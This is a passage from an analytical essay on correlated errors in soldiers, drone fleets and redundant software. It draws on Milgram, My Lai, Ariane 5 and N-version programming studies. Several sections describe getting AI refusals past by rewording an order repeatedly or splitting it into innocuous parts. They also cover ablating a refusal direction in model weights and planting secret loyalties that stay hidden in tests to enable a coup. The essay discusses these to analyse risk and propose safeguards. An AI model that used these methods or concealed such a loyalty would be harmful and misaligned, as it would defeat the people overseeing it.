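In simulations published in 2008, Ghaffarzadegan found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Hiring more guards improved security at first, but managers then had trouble supervising them all, more traitors got in, and security fell. Shirking wasted effort and made the traitor problem worse. Risk-taking did not cause a decline by itself, but left the system more exposed to traitors. The simulations show that the mechanisms can produce the effect Sagan described under the chosen assumptions, but not that this happens at real sites.

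### Experts and language models in a war game

Few studies directly compare how much humans and machines vary. In one, *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the military, intelligence, government or academia and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the American president in a fictional 2026 crisis with China near Taiwan. The researchers gave the same scenario to three OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

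The game had two moves and 21 possible actions. Teams first decided when American forces could fire and whether to use a new AI weapon. The president then used the weapon regardless of their advice. It misfired and caused casualties among Chinese militia crews, and the teams had to plan a response. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and China's reaction, giving eight versions of the game. They ran 80 games with each model for each setup they tested. In every game, a single model wrote the discussion for a team of six.

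The researchers found no statistically significant difference between GPT-3.5 and the human teams in how often they chose 16 of the 21 actions. The same was true for GPT-4 on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9. The models also differed from one another, with GPT-3.5 more likely than the others to fire on Chinese vessels.

These frequencies can also be used to measure variety. If a fraction *f* of teams choose an action, two teams picked at random will disagree about it with probability 2*f*(1−*f*). If a model picks the action in the same fraction of its runs, two of those runs will differ as often as two teams do. By this measure, GPT-3.5 was about as varied as the experts on most single actions, which counts against the view that copies always act alike. However, the variation comes partly from randomness in how a language model picks its words, which a drone's image classifier usually lacks.

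The models' answers varied, but not for the reasons people's do. When Lamparth and colleagues described every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath, the models' choices did not change significantly. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed and mostly made short statements, even when instructed to disagree. The researchers call this a "farcical harmony". Advisers who rarely object provide little check, even when the final answers vary.

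The human teams may also have adjusted more between moves. Teams that took aggressive actions in the first move did so again in the second 94% of the time, while teams that took calming actions repeated them 65% of the time. For GPT-4o the figures were 100% and 86%. With only 48 human teams, the margins of error are wide, and the 65% could be anywhere from 50% to 78%.

All three models are now very old. The version of GPT-4 dates from November 2023 and GPT-4o from May 2024. The researchers expected better models to produce better discussions, so the results are poor evidence of how a model released in late 2026 would play.

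Later work has not repeated the full comparison with human experts. In late 2024, Aryan Shrivastava, Jessica Hullman and Lamparth used a similar war game and found that five language models often gave substantially different written answers when asked the same question again. In a 2026 study of simulated nuclear crises, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play against one another, with no human group for comparison.

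Survey research found less variation than the war games did. Peter Park, Philipp Schoenegger and Chongyang Zhu gave a GPT-3.5 model questions from a large psychology project, and on some matters of opinion it gave almost the same answer every time, although people had disagreed. So even one family of models can give varied answers to some questions and nearly uniform answers to others. None of these studies measured how often people and machines make the same mistake in combat.

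### How strongly soldiers' errors correlate

No one appears to have published a measurement of how strongly soldiers' failures are correlated across an army. The Black Hawk and Vincennes cases make it hard to believe that people in one crew or one operation err almost independently. But investigators study disasters, in which the checks failed, and seldom the many occasions when a wingman said "wait" and prevented one. Accident reports therefore make joint failures look more common than they are.

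Surveys give a rough idea of how alike soldiers in one unit can be. The US Army psychologist Paul Bliese reported in 2000 that answers from two members of the same unit typically had a correlation of 0.05 to 0.20 in the army data he had worked with. The questions were mostly about matters such as leadership and morale, so soldiers' mistakes could be more or less correlated than their answers.

Suppose 1,000 soldiers serve in ten companies of 100, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of making a serious mistake on a given night. If the failure correlation is 0.1 within a company and zero between companies, the effective number of independent soldiers is about 92. If harm also grows with the square of the number of failures, 1,000 identical machines that always fail together would have to fail about 84 times less often than each soldier to keep expected harm from being higher.

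If the errors of soldiers in different companies also have a correlation of only 0.02, perhaps because the soldiers share doctrine or an intelligence report, the effective number drops to 35, and the copies need to be only about 33 times more reliable. This weak correlation has a large effect because each soldier has 99 comrades in the same company and 900 outside it. An army that wants its soldiers to err independently should therefore worry most about influences that reach every unit, even if each influence is slight.

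The software that soldiers now use to choose targets can make their errors less independent. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies to Heller's comparison of fallible humans with machines by arguing that human and machine error are becoming hard to separate. Armies mostly plan to have people and AI work together. If every company of soldiers comes to rely on the same model, earlier measurements of how independently soldiers err would no longer apply.

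An army could measure the correlation by putting many crews through the same simulated engagements, some with a misleading radar label or a false intelligence report. It would then compare how often two crews from the same unit failed in the same engagement with how often two crews from different units did. A second set of trials could let crew members talk, to see whether they corrected the false report or spread it. Bunn recommends using mock attacks to collect similar data on guards, with people outside the guard force designing the exercises. He warns that guards know when they are being tested, which would probably make them shirk less than on an ordinary night.

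## When the fault lies in the order

Weapons can work as designed and still do great harm if the order is wrong. The order may be mistaken, as when a commander picks the wrong village from a list. It may be unlawful, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Or it may be forged by someone with no authority to give it.

### The path of a bad order

Suppose a general orders an attack on a compound that is really a school. Staff officers have to work out which building the general means, which weapons to use and when to attack. This takes time, and better information may arrive meanwhile. A battalion commander who knows the area may call back to ask about the school. If the general insists, a company commander or a soldier may refuse. If the attack goes ahead, a witness may report it, which could prevent the next one.

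A chain of command can often stop a faulty order even if no single level is very reliable. If each of four levels has an independent one in five chance of stopping the order, it gets through 41% of the time. The order is more likely to get through if all four levels trust the same wrong map.

In a fleet, the same order is a digital message. Each drone checks that the sender holds the right key and then carries out the order.

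| Step | Human chain | Fleet with no trained refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Voices, uniforms, paperwork and code words, which can fool people | A digital signature, very hard to forge without the key |
| Interpretation | Each level works out the details and may notice an absurdity | Every copy reads the message in the same way |
| Delay | Minutes to days | Seconds or less |
| Query | Anyone in the chain can ask whether the sender means it | Only if designers built it in |
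| Refusal | Possible at every level, at some personal risk | None |
| Report | Witnesses may talk to investigators or journalists | Logs, if someone outside the chain can read them |

Machines should do better than people against forged orders because they can check an order's cryptographic signature. In 1906 Wilhelm Voigt, a shoemaker, put on a second-hand captain's uniform and took command of about ten soldiers near Berlin. They helped him arrest the mayor of Köpenick, and he left with the town's cash. A signature check would have stopped Voigt because he had no key, but it would not have stopped someone who had stolen one. The check also only concerns who sent an order, so a mistaken or unlawful order from the real general always passes.

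Logs could also be more complete than the memories of frightened witnesses. Replacing people with machines removes the steps that depend on somebody thinking about what the order means. The value of those steps depends on how often people object.

### Milgram's experiments

The psychologist Stanley Milgram studied obedience at Yale in 1961 and 1962. An experimenter told each participant to give a stranger electric shocks, rising to 450 volts, for wrong answers. The shocks were fake and the stranger was an actor. In some versions, other supposed participants were actors too. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions with 740 participants in total. Overall, 44% went up to the maximum shock, but the rate varied greatly between versions.

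| Version | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Standard version, participant alone with the experimenter | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Two fellow participants refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Two fellow participants press the participant to obey | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| A fellow participant gives the shocks while the participant reads out the questions | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| The experimenter leaves the room but can be reached by phone | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
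| The participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

When participants could choose the shock level, almost none gave the highest, so most of those who obeyed were probably doing something they would not have done unprompted. Participants refused far more often after seeing two others refuse. In the combined analysis, peer pressure to disobey had a clear effect, but pressure to obey did not. Participants also obeyed more readily when somebody else pressed the switch, which is worrying for any organisation that divides an unlawful task into small jobs.

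Obedience also fell when authorities disagreed. Scientific American reports that nobody reached 450 volts when two experimenters gave conflicting instructions. Haslam and colleagues count 4 of 20 participants who did, because they used the second part of that version. The first part ended at 150 volts. Both figures are far below the standard rate.

These numbers are rough, since with only 40 people in a version, the true rate behind the 10% could be anywhere from about 3% to 24%. Researchers still argue over whether "obedience" is the right word, and archival work has found troubling differences between Milgram's published accounts and what happened in the laboratory. The participants were also civilians who faced no court martial for walking out. Still, high compliance has not disappeared. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski,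 2025) describes an experiment in which 36 of 40 participants in one condition pressed all ten switches, though the last was only 150 volts.

Milgram's results suggest that refusals within a group are strongly correlated. Suppose that in half of all groups the first people to act rebel and 90% of the others then refuse, while in the other half the first people press the rest to obey and 27.5% refuse. The average refusal rate is then 59%, and the formula for a rate that varies from group to group gives a correlation of about 0.4 between two people's refusals in the same group. That is several times the 0.05 to 0.20 that Bliese found in soldiers' survey answers, though Milgram designed his groups to push people hard in one direction.

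### Reserve Police Battalion 101

Christopher Browning's history *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes how Major Wilhelm Trapp assembled the nearly 500 men of the German Reserve Police Battalion 101 outside the Polish village of Józefów on 13 July 1942. Their orders were to take the Jewish men who could work to a labour camp and shoot the rest of the village's Jews. Trapp told them that any of the older men who did not feel up to it could step out.

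One man stepped forward. His captain began to berate him, but Trapp silenced the captain, and ten or twelve more men then joined him. The rest of the battalion shot about 1,500 people that day. Browning estimates that 10 to 20% of the men assigned to the firing squads got out of the shooting at some point, many by asking for other duties or slipping away after it had begun.

The scene resembles Milgram's version with the rebels, because others followed once one man had refused and escaped punishment. But the effect was much smaller, since at least 80% of those assigned to shoot kept shooting, although their commander, Trapp, had offered a way out. The refusals also saved few lives, if any, because he still had more than enough men. When a small part of a force can carry out an order, most of the force has to refuse before the victims are any safer.

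Browning emphasizes the pressure men felt to conform, since stepping out meant leaving the killing to their comrades. The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen studied the same battalion and blamed a murderous antisemitism widespread in German society. The two explanations differ greatly, but both describe an influence on hundreds of men at once.

### Hugh Thompson at My Lai

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers of Charlie Company killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. The US Army counted 347 dead, and the Vietnamese memorial lists 504. Captain Ernest Medina had briefed the company the evening before, and his men later disagreed about whether he had told them to kill women and children. Several soldiers refused to shoot, but the others kept shooting.

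Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, saw the bodies while flying over the village. He landed between a group of soldiers and the villagers they were chasing, and told his two crewmen to fire on the Americans if they shot at the civilians. He then persuaded other helicopter pilots to fly about ten villagers to safety. His protests, made by radio and in person, went up the chain of command, and the company received an order to stop the killing.

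Thompson was unusually independent of the men he stopped. He belonged to a different unit, had not attended Medina's briefing and could see the whole scene from the air. He was also armed and had a radio, so he could act on what he saw. A drone overhead that ran the same model and had received the same order as the drones on the ground would have only one of these sources of independence, the view from above.

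His intervention was also rare. Around a hundred soldiers had gone into the village, yet the Army at first publicly reported a victory in which 128 enemy fighters were killed. The public learned the truth only in November 1969, after Ron Ridenhour, a soldier who had not been there, heard about the massacre from men who had taken part in the operation and wrote to officials and members of Congress.

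### Would soldiers report their comrades?

In 2006 the American commander in Iraq asked for an assessment of his troops' ethics, and a US Army team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines. According to Warner (2011), in *Engaged Leadership*, this was the first systematic study of battlefield ethics in a combat zone since the Second World War.

Press reports at the time, including *U.S. Marines unlikely to report civilian abuse* (2007), said that 55% of soldiers and 40% of Marines would report a comrade for killing or injuring an innocent civilian. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) puts the soldiers' figure at 44%, or 581 of 1,320. The 55% figure may reflect statistical adjustment or the removal of blank answers. The shares were lower for lesser offences, at 36% for mistreating a civilian and 31% for needlessly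 destroying property.

The survey may not represent the whole force, because officials chose the units that had seen the most combat, according to the Associated Press. It also measured only what soldiers said they would do. Mental Health Advisory Team V (2008), the report on the following year's survey, cautions that nobody had validated the scales and that attitudes are only weakly linked to behaviour. Soldiers could well report less often than they said they would, since answering an anonymous survey carries no risk.

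If five people witness a killing and each independently has a 44% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 94%. But if everyone in a company follows the same unwritten rule about informing on comrades, the chance stays at 44% however many people were watching. The long silence after My Lai suggests that witnesses' decisions can be closer to shared than independent.

The stress that leads to abuse is also concentrated within companies. In the 2007 survey, a soldier's company accounted for 45% of the variation in combat experience. Warner and colleagues found that frequent and intense combat was the strongest predictor of unethical conduct. Witnesses to an abuse have therefore probably been through the same fighting as the person who committed it.

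Training seems to help. In the winter of 2007–08, leaders in one American division taught their own subordinates about battlefield ethics in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, with clips from war films such as *Platoon*. In one brigade, the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36% before the training to 59% about three months after. The share who admitted needlessly damaging property fell from 14% to 5%. There was no untrained brigade for comparison, so some of the change could have come from a quieter period in the war. But if the training did cause most of it, a single script changed how some 3,500 people thought and behaved within weeks, and a worse script could presumably have made them more willing to do wrong.

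### Why copies refuse together or not at all

Developers can train a model to refuse unlawful orders, and the model could easily outperform these soldiers. It wouldn't fear a court martial or its comrades' contempt, and it could apply the same legal test at the end of a long night as at the start. Developers could also check it against thousands of invented orders before anyone armed it.

Drones running identical copies of a model will nearly always give the same answer to an order in the same words, so refusal does not spread from one drone to another. Their answers may differ if they depend on what each drone's camera sees, or if the model picks its words at random and the order is a borderline case. For a clear order sent to every drone, the failure correlation is close to 1.

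The consequences depend on how many units are needed to carry out the order. In the table, a hypothetical force of 1,000 receives an unlawful order. In the row where refusal spreads, the whole force follows either the rebels or the conformists in the Milgram example, with equal probability.

| Force | Average refusal rate | Order succeeds if it needs 700 units | Order succeeds if it needs 300 units |
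|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers who refuse independently | 59% | practically never | practically always |
| Soldiers whose refusal spreads | 59% | 48% | 50% |
| Copies | 59% | 41% | 41% |
| Copies with better training | 99% | 1% | 1% |

Soldiers who decide independently are the best protection against an order that needs most of the force, even though four in ten would obey, but they can't prevent a massacre that needs only 300 willing people. If refusal spreads from soldier to soldier, they lose most of their advantage against the first kind of order. Copies that refuse no more often on average then do slightly better than the soldiers, and copies that refuse 99% of the time do much better. The argument for relying on human conscience is therefore weaker than it looks if soldiers' decisions are correlated, and the argument for copies depends on whether anyone can trust the 99% refusal rate.

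That trust is hard to establish, because a dishonest commander can choose the wording. If each new wording has an independent 1% chance of getting past the model, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 63%. Unlike a soldier, a model may have no memory of the earlier attempts. The commander could also split the order into harmless-looking parts, so that one drone only marks a building and another only fires at the mark. Splitting up a task works on people too, as Milgram showed with participants who only read out the questions.

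One change to the model can also remove every refusal at once. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues examined 13 openly available chat models and found that refusal in each depended largely on a single direction in the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing a request. Erasing that direction made the models comply with harmful requests and left their other abilities mostly intact. Newer models may be harder to alter, but the experiment shows that someone who can edit the weights may need only a small change to stop a whole fleet from refusing. To stop an army from refusing, a tyrant would have to replace or intimidate its officers, and many people would notice.

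Mistaken refusals are correlated too. If copies wrongly refuse one lawful order in a thousand and receive ten orders a day, the whole fleet wrongly refuses an order about once every hundred days. An enemy who learned what triggers these refusals could cause one on the day of an invasion, perhaps by painting red crosses on tanks.

Commanders will therefore want an override. But an override that can cancel mistaken refusals can also cancel correct ones, so whoever controls it can make the machines obey any order.

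### Why rulers have needed many people

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought in April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone seizing power has needed the cooperation of many people, above all soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems take over their work, a small group could seize power without their cooperation.

In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government. Officers of Alpha, an elite KGB unit, declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. A fleet of obedient drones would have carried out the assault if ordered to.

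A fleet could come to serve one person in two ways. Its designers could openly make it loyal to the head of government or another leader, or someone at the developer could give the model a secret loyalty that stays hidden in tests and takes effect on the day of a coup. A secret loyalty is a common cause in the strictest sense, because one act of tampering compromises every copy. A human conspirator has to recruit officers one at a time, and any of them may reveal the plot.

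History only partly supports the argument, since rulers have often found all the cooperation they needed, as they did with Battalion 101. A coup may also need few active participants. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that officers mostly side with whoever they expect to win, which is why plotters hurry to capture the radio station. If so, armies tend to accept or reject a coup as a block, much as identical machines would. But plotters can't be sure beforehand what an army will do, whereas with a fleet of identical machines they could find out by testing one copy in private.

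For now, drones also need people to charge, load and repair them. Those people could still refuse, although they may not know where the drones are going.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic makes a similar historical argument in the constitution it published in January 2026, which sets out how its Claude models should think and behave. Anthropic argues that illegitimate seizures of power have needed "many hands", and it wants Claude to see itself as one or more of those hands and refuse to help, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude is supposed to refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic. Helping a group seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or social control is one of the few things the constitution forbids outright.

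The constitution also notes that all copies of one model generation have the same weights, so their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound. It gives this as one reason for Claude to be cautious about acting on its own judgement. Others are that Claude often can't verify what it hears or pause to consult a colleague, and that people may deceive it. Claude may decline a task and say why, like a conscientious objector, but should not lie, sabotage work or resist correction. Under those rules a model could hold its fire, as some soldiers did at My Lai, but could not threaten to shoot, as Thompson did.

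The distinction between refusing an order and stopping the operation by force makes sense for copies of a model, because a model that wrongly decided to use force might do so everywhere at once. But refusal alone doesn't save anyone when other forces are willing to carry out the order.

The constitution's protection has limits. As published, it covers Anthropic's mainstream, generally available models, and the company said that some models for specialised uses did not fully fit it. A military could therefore be using a model with different rules. In *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak welcomes the concern about human takeovers but expects preventing them to depend more on human decisions than on how models behave. He also points out that a model knows much less than a human employee about all the ways it is being used. A drone ordered to guard a parliament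 building may be unable to tell whether it is protecting the members or locking them out.

### Several approvers, several suppliers and the supplier's veto

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and to have outsiders check the models for secret loyalties. They also want governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and to divide control over it so that no small group can direct enough of it to take over.

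Armies already require two officers to act together to use nuclear weapons. A drone fleet could apply the same principle through cryptography, requiring signatures from three separate institutions for certain orders, such as any deployment inside the country. If each institution had an independent one in ten chance of approving an unlawful order, the chance of all three approving it would be one in a thousand, but this could rise to nearly one in ten if one president had appointed all three heads. A plotter would also need to win over only three people, instead of thousands of soldiers. Collecting three signatures takes time that an air-defence commander may not have, so the rule would suit planned operations better than emergencies.

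If four companies each supplied a quarter of the fleet, a secret loyalty planted at one of them would reach only that quarter, provided the companies did not build on the same underlying model. A coup that needed most of the force would then fail. One that needed only a quarter might still succeed unless the other machines fought the disloyal ones instead of just refusing to join them.

The strongest resistance comes from the armed forces, who object that a supplier should not be able to veto a government's lawful orders. A company's executives answer to shareholders rather than voters, and a refusal they had trained into a model might first appear in the middle of a battle. The dispute became public in February 2026, when the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic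 would not give way, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. They were arguing over terms of use rather than trained refusals, but a military that rejects limits in a contract is unlikely to welcome limits trained into the model.

The objection is persuasive against a company's own policies but much less so against the law. American soldiers must already disobey a plainly criminal order, so the armed forces have long accepted that thousands of individuals can refuse such orders. A government could prevent any company from having a veto by writing the legal rules itself, having its own lawyers and engineers test them, and requiring every supplier to train its models to follow them.

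The executive would instead have an override, along with the power to rewrite the rules before giving an unlawful order. To prevent that, any rule change or use of the override would need consent from a body that the executive does not control, such as a court or a legislative committee. That body could take its time reviewing rule changes in peacetime. Reviewing an override during an attack is harder, because a committee that takes an hour to answer leaves the whole fleet idle in the meantime, and one that has agreed to answer within a minute will probably approve whatever it receives.

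## Backup systems and voting between different designs

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, lost its guidance about 30 seconds after lift-off, swerved and broke up. It had two inertial reference systems, which measure how a rocket is turning and moving. They ran side by side so that the flight computer could switch to the backup if the active unit failed. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), they had identical hardware and software. The backup shut down first, and the active unit followed about a twentieth of a second later for the same reason.

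Both units had tried to store a value linked to the rocket's horizontal speed as a 16-bit integer, but the value exceeded the maximum of 32,767. The software came from the older Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed much more slowly and never reached the limit. The calculation had no use after liftoff. On Ariane 4 it let crews quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they had done once, in 1989.

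The rocket could have survived the overflow if the specification had not required a unit to shut down after any error. This rule assumed that a part had broken and that the other unit was healthy. When both units had shut down, the flight computer treated the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The board traced the shutdown rule to a culture of planning only for random hardware failures, and recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates instead of shutting down.

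If two units each have an independent one in 1,000 chance of breaking down during a launch, the chance of losing both is one in a million. The second unit did not protect against the overflow, because Ariane 5's flight path triggered the same fault in both. A backup written by another team might have survived. But the specification did not include that flight path, so a second team could have made the same wrong assumption about speed.

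### Why separate teams write programs that fail together

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, and the finished programs vote on the output. If each program fails on 1% of inputs and the failures are independent, two programs both fail on 0.01%. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that having the teams work separately is not enough to justify assuming independent failures.

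They imagine a large population of programmers who could have written the program. For any input *x*, the difficulty θ(*x*) is the fraction of them whose programs would fail on it. If a customer picks two programmers at random, both programs fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Over all the inputs that occur in use, one program fails with probability E[θ], the average difficulty, and both fail with probability E[θ²]. The gap between the true joint failure rate and the one that independence predicts is

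E[θ²] − (E[θ])² = Var(θ).

This variance is positive unless all inputs that occur are equally difficult. In practice some inputs are harder than others, so programs written by separate teams will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The mathematics is the same as for drones with an unknown failure rate, except that θ now varies from input to input.

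Suppose 2% of inputs have a difficulty, θ, of 0.5 and the rest have a difficulty of 0. Each program fails on 1% of inputs. Two programs both fail on 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.5%, of inputs, fifty times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent. A two-out-of-three vote fails on 1% of inputs, the same as a single program, because the probability that at least two of three programs fail on a hard input is 3θ² − 2θ³, which is 0.5 when θ is 0.5.

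The table compares this case with others in which a single program also fails 1% of the time.

| Difficulty of the inputs | Both of two programs fail | Two-out-of-three vote fails |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs at 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 10% of inputs at 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.28% |
| 2% of inputs at 0.5 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1.25% of inputs at 0.8 | 0.8% | 1.12% |

In the bottom row, voting raises the failure rate, because most programmers get the hard inputs wrong and outvote the few who get them right. Adding more programs would not help, because the vote's failure rate would approach 1.25%, the share of inputs that most programmers get wrong. But if every input has a difficulty below 0.5, adding programs always helps, though often much less than it would if the programs failed independently.

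Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of difficulty, so they tried distributions they thought reasonable. In one, a single program failed twice in 10,000 runs. Having five programs vote cut that rate about a hundredfold, but it would have cut it more than a hundred-thousandfold if the programs had failed independently. Getting the rate below one in a billion took seventeen programs, when five would have been enough under independence.

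### Deliberately different methods

In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to teams that work in different ways. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, explains their central point, which is that inputs that are hard under one method need not be hard under another. If method A has difficulty θ_A and method B has difficulty θ_B, a program of each kind fails together with probability

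E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so programs written by two different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose each method has a difficulty of 0.5 on 2% of inputs and 0 on the rest, and the two sets of hard inputs do not overlap. Each program still fails 1% of the time, but the two never fail together.

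The advantage over independence disappears quickly if the two methods find the same inputs hard. If a tenth of the hard inputs are hard under both methods, the programs fail together on 0.05% of inputs. That is a tenth of the rate for two programs written by the same method, but five times the rate for programs that fail independently. To match independence, the methods can share only one hard input in fifty.

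Bishop also describes real faults that could not cause joint failures. In a follow-up to a project on programs for shutting down nuclear reactors, researchers switched on pairs of faults from early versions of the programs and counted how often both caused a failure. Some pairs failed together far more often than chance would predict, and others far less often. In the pairs that failed together less often, one program's fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and the other's could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so at least one program was always right. Nobody had planned this, and it would be hard to arrange on purpose.

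### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the best-known test of N-version programming. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a small program to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students knew the purpose of the experiment and were told not to discuss their work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

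The 27 programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if their failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

One program from California failed 97 times, and on 94 of those tests a particular program from Virginia failed too. If the failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.2. The programmers had never met, so they presumably found the same parts of the problem difficult. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give a different answer after rounding. Three points lie on a line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and other students checked for only one of these. About half of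 the 45 faults the researchers found involved more than one program.

Voting still helped. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that a single program failed on average about 700 times in a million tests, and a group of three voting together about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed about once.

### The dispute over the experiment

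The reply addressed criticism from Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students. They objected that the programs were short, that students had written them without a set development method, and that 200 tests were too few for life-critical software. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. The critics also cited UCLA's study of six flight-control programs, in which identical faults were rare.

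Knight and Leveson responded that the UCLA study had never tested whether failures were independent. Programs can fail together because of different faults, so counting identical faults does not show whether their failures are independent. They also argued that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed so much of the design that the six programs were almost the same. They had concluded only that independence did not hold for the problem in their own experiment, and that nobody should assume it when calculating the reliability of a critical system.

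A larger NASA experiment supported Knight and Leveson. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* covers twenty versions of an aerospace program written by sixty programmers from four universities. The team, which included John Kelly, one of the critics, also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently. It is less clear how much voting helped in that experiment. Figures in Knight and Leveson's reply suggest that groups of three failed about thirty times less often than single programs, but Bishop reports that an unbiased estimate put the improvement at only a factor of four.

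Bishop also gives the critics some support. The launch program combines many yes-or-no conditions, and an error in one often doesn't affect the result. For example, if a rule requires condition A or condition B, a mistake about A has no effect when B is true. Mistakes about A in two programs can therefore cause failures only when B is false, and B is false on the same inputs for both. If B is false on 1% of inputs, two unrelated mistakes about A will cause joint failures a hundred times more often than independence predicts. Bishop thinks the launch program may be close to a worst case for this effect. A drone's decision to fire would probably combine conditions in a similar way, since the target must be hostile, inside the permitted area and clear of civilians.

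A stricter process also seems to reduce shared faults. In a later flight-control experiment by the University of Iowa and the company Rockwell, an organiser sent every specification correction to all the teams and checked that they had acted on it. After two rounds of acceptance tests, 11 of the 12 programs had no known faults. Even the versions that had passed only the first round failed about 13 times less often when run in groups of three than when run alone. Much of the improvement came from the programs having fewer faults to begin with, which would also have made a single program safer.

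Writing programs separately does not remove errors in the specification they share. In a German reactor experiment, 12 of the 104 faults researchers found came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults were left, and 10 of those came from the specification. Testing had removed most of the programmers' own mistakes but few of the specification faults. If a weapon's specification defines an enemy vehicle wrongly, three programs that follow it will all attack the wrong vehicle.

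### The experiment repeated with AI coding agents

In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the launch experiment with AI agents instead of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*). They gave the original specification to 23 models from several companies and asked each model for one program in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 preliminary tests.

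In the million tests that followed, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and had each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed.

Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right method is to find the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger if the points are nearly in a line. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the smallest circle has a radius of 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. A program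 with this mistake will wrongly report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 2.

The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 tests. Any group of three that contains at least two of them fails on all 419, and 31% of the possible groups do. This accounts for nearly all of the 131 failures that remained on average after voting, which removed almost every mistake that only one program made. Increasing the group size to five would have helped only slightly, since 27% of the possible groups would still fail on those tests.

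The fall from 387 to 131 also overstates the benefit of voting, because one very bad program caused more than half of all the failures by single programs. Without that program, voting would have cut the average only from about 173 to 123.

Changing the programming language did little to prevent the shared mistake. Among pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same tests. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. That explanation fits some smaller faults in how the programs compared angles, but the circle mistake looks more like a widespread misunderstanding of geometry. The programs from OpenAI's Codex agent that passed the preliminary tests never failed, so a customer who had known this could have done better by using one of them than by letting a random group of programs vote.

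A broader study of generated code reached a less favourable result. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) tested programs that twelve models wrote for 224 contest problems. On average, single programs passed every test for a problem in 88% of cases, voting groups of three in 90% and groups of five in 91%. The groups improved on single programs less than half as much as they would have if their programs had failed independently, and about a quarter as much when one model wrote all the programs.

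The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair whose failures overlapped least, achieved 69% of the possible improvement in groups of five. But no combination was more reliable than GPT-OSS alone. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed, which is where a backup would be most useful.

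Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models of the time, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. Errors may also overlap to a different degree in trained models that recognise targets than in programs that follow precise instructions.

### Using disagreements before deployment

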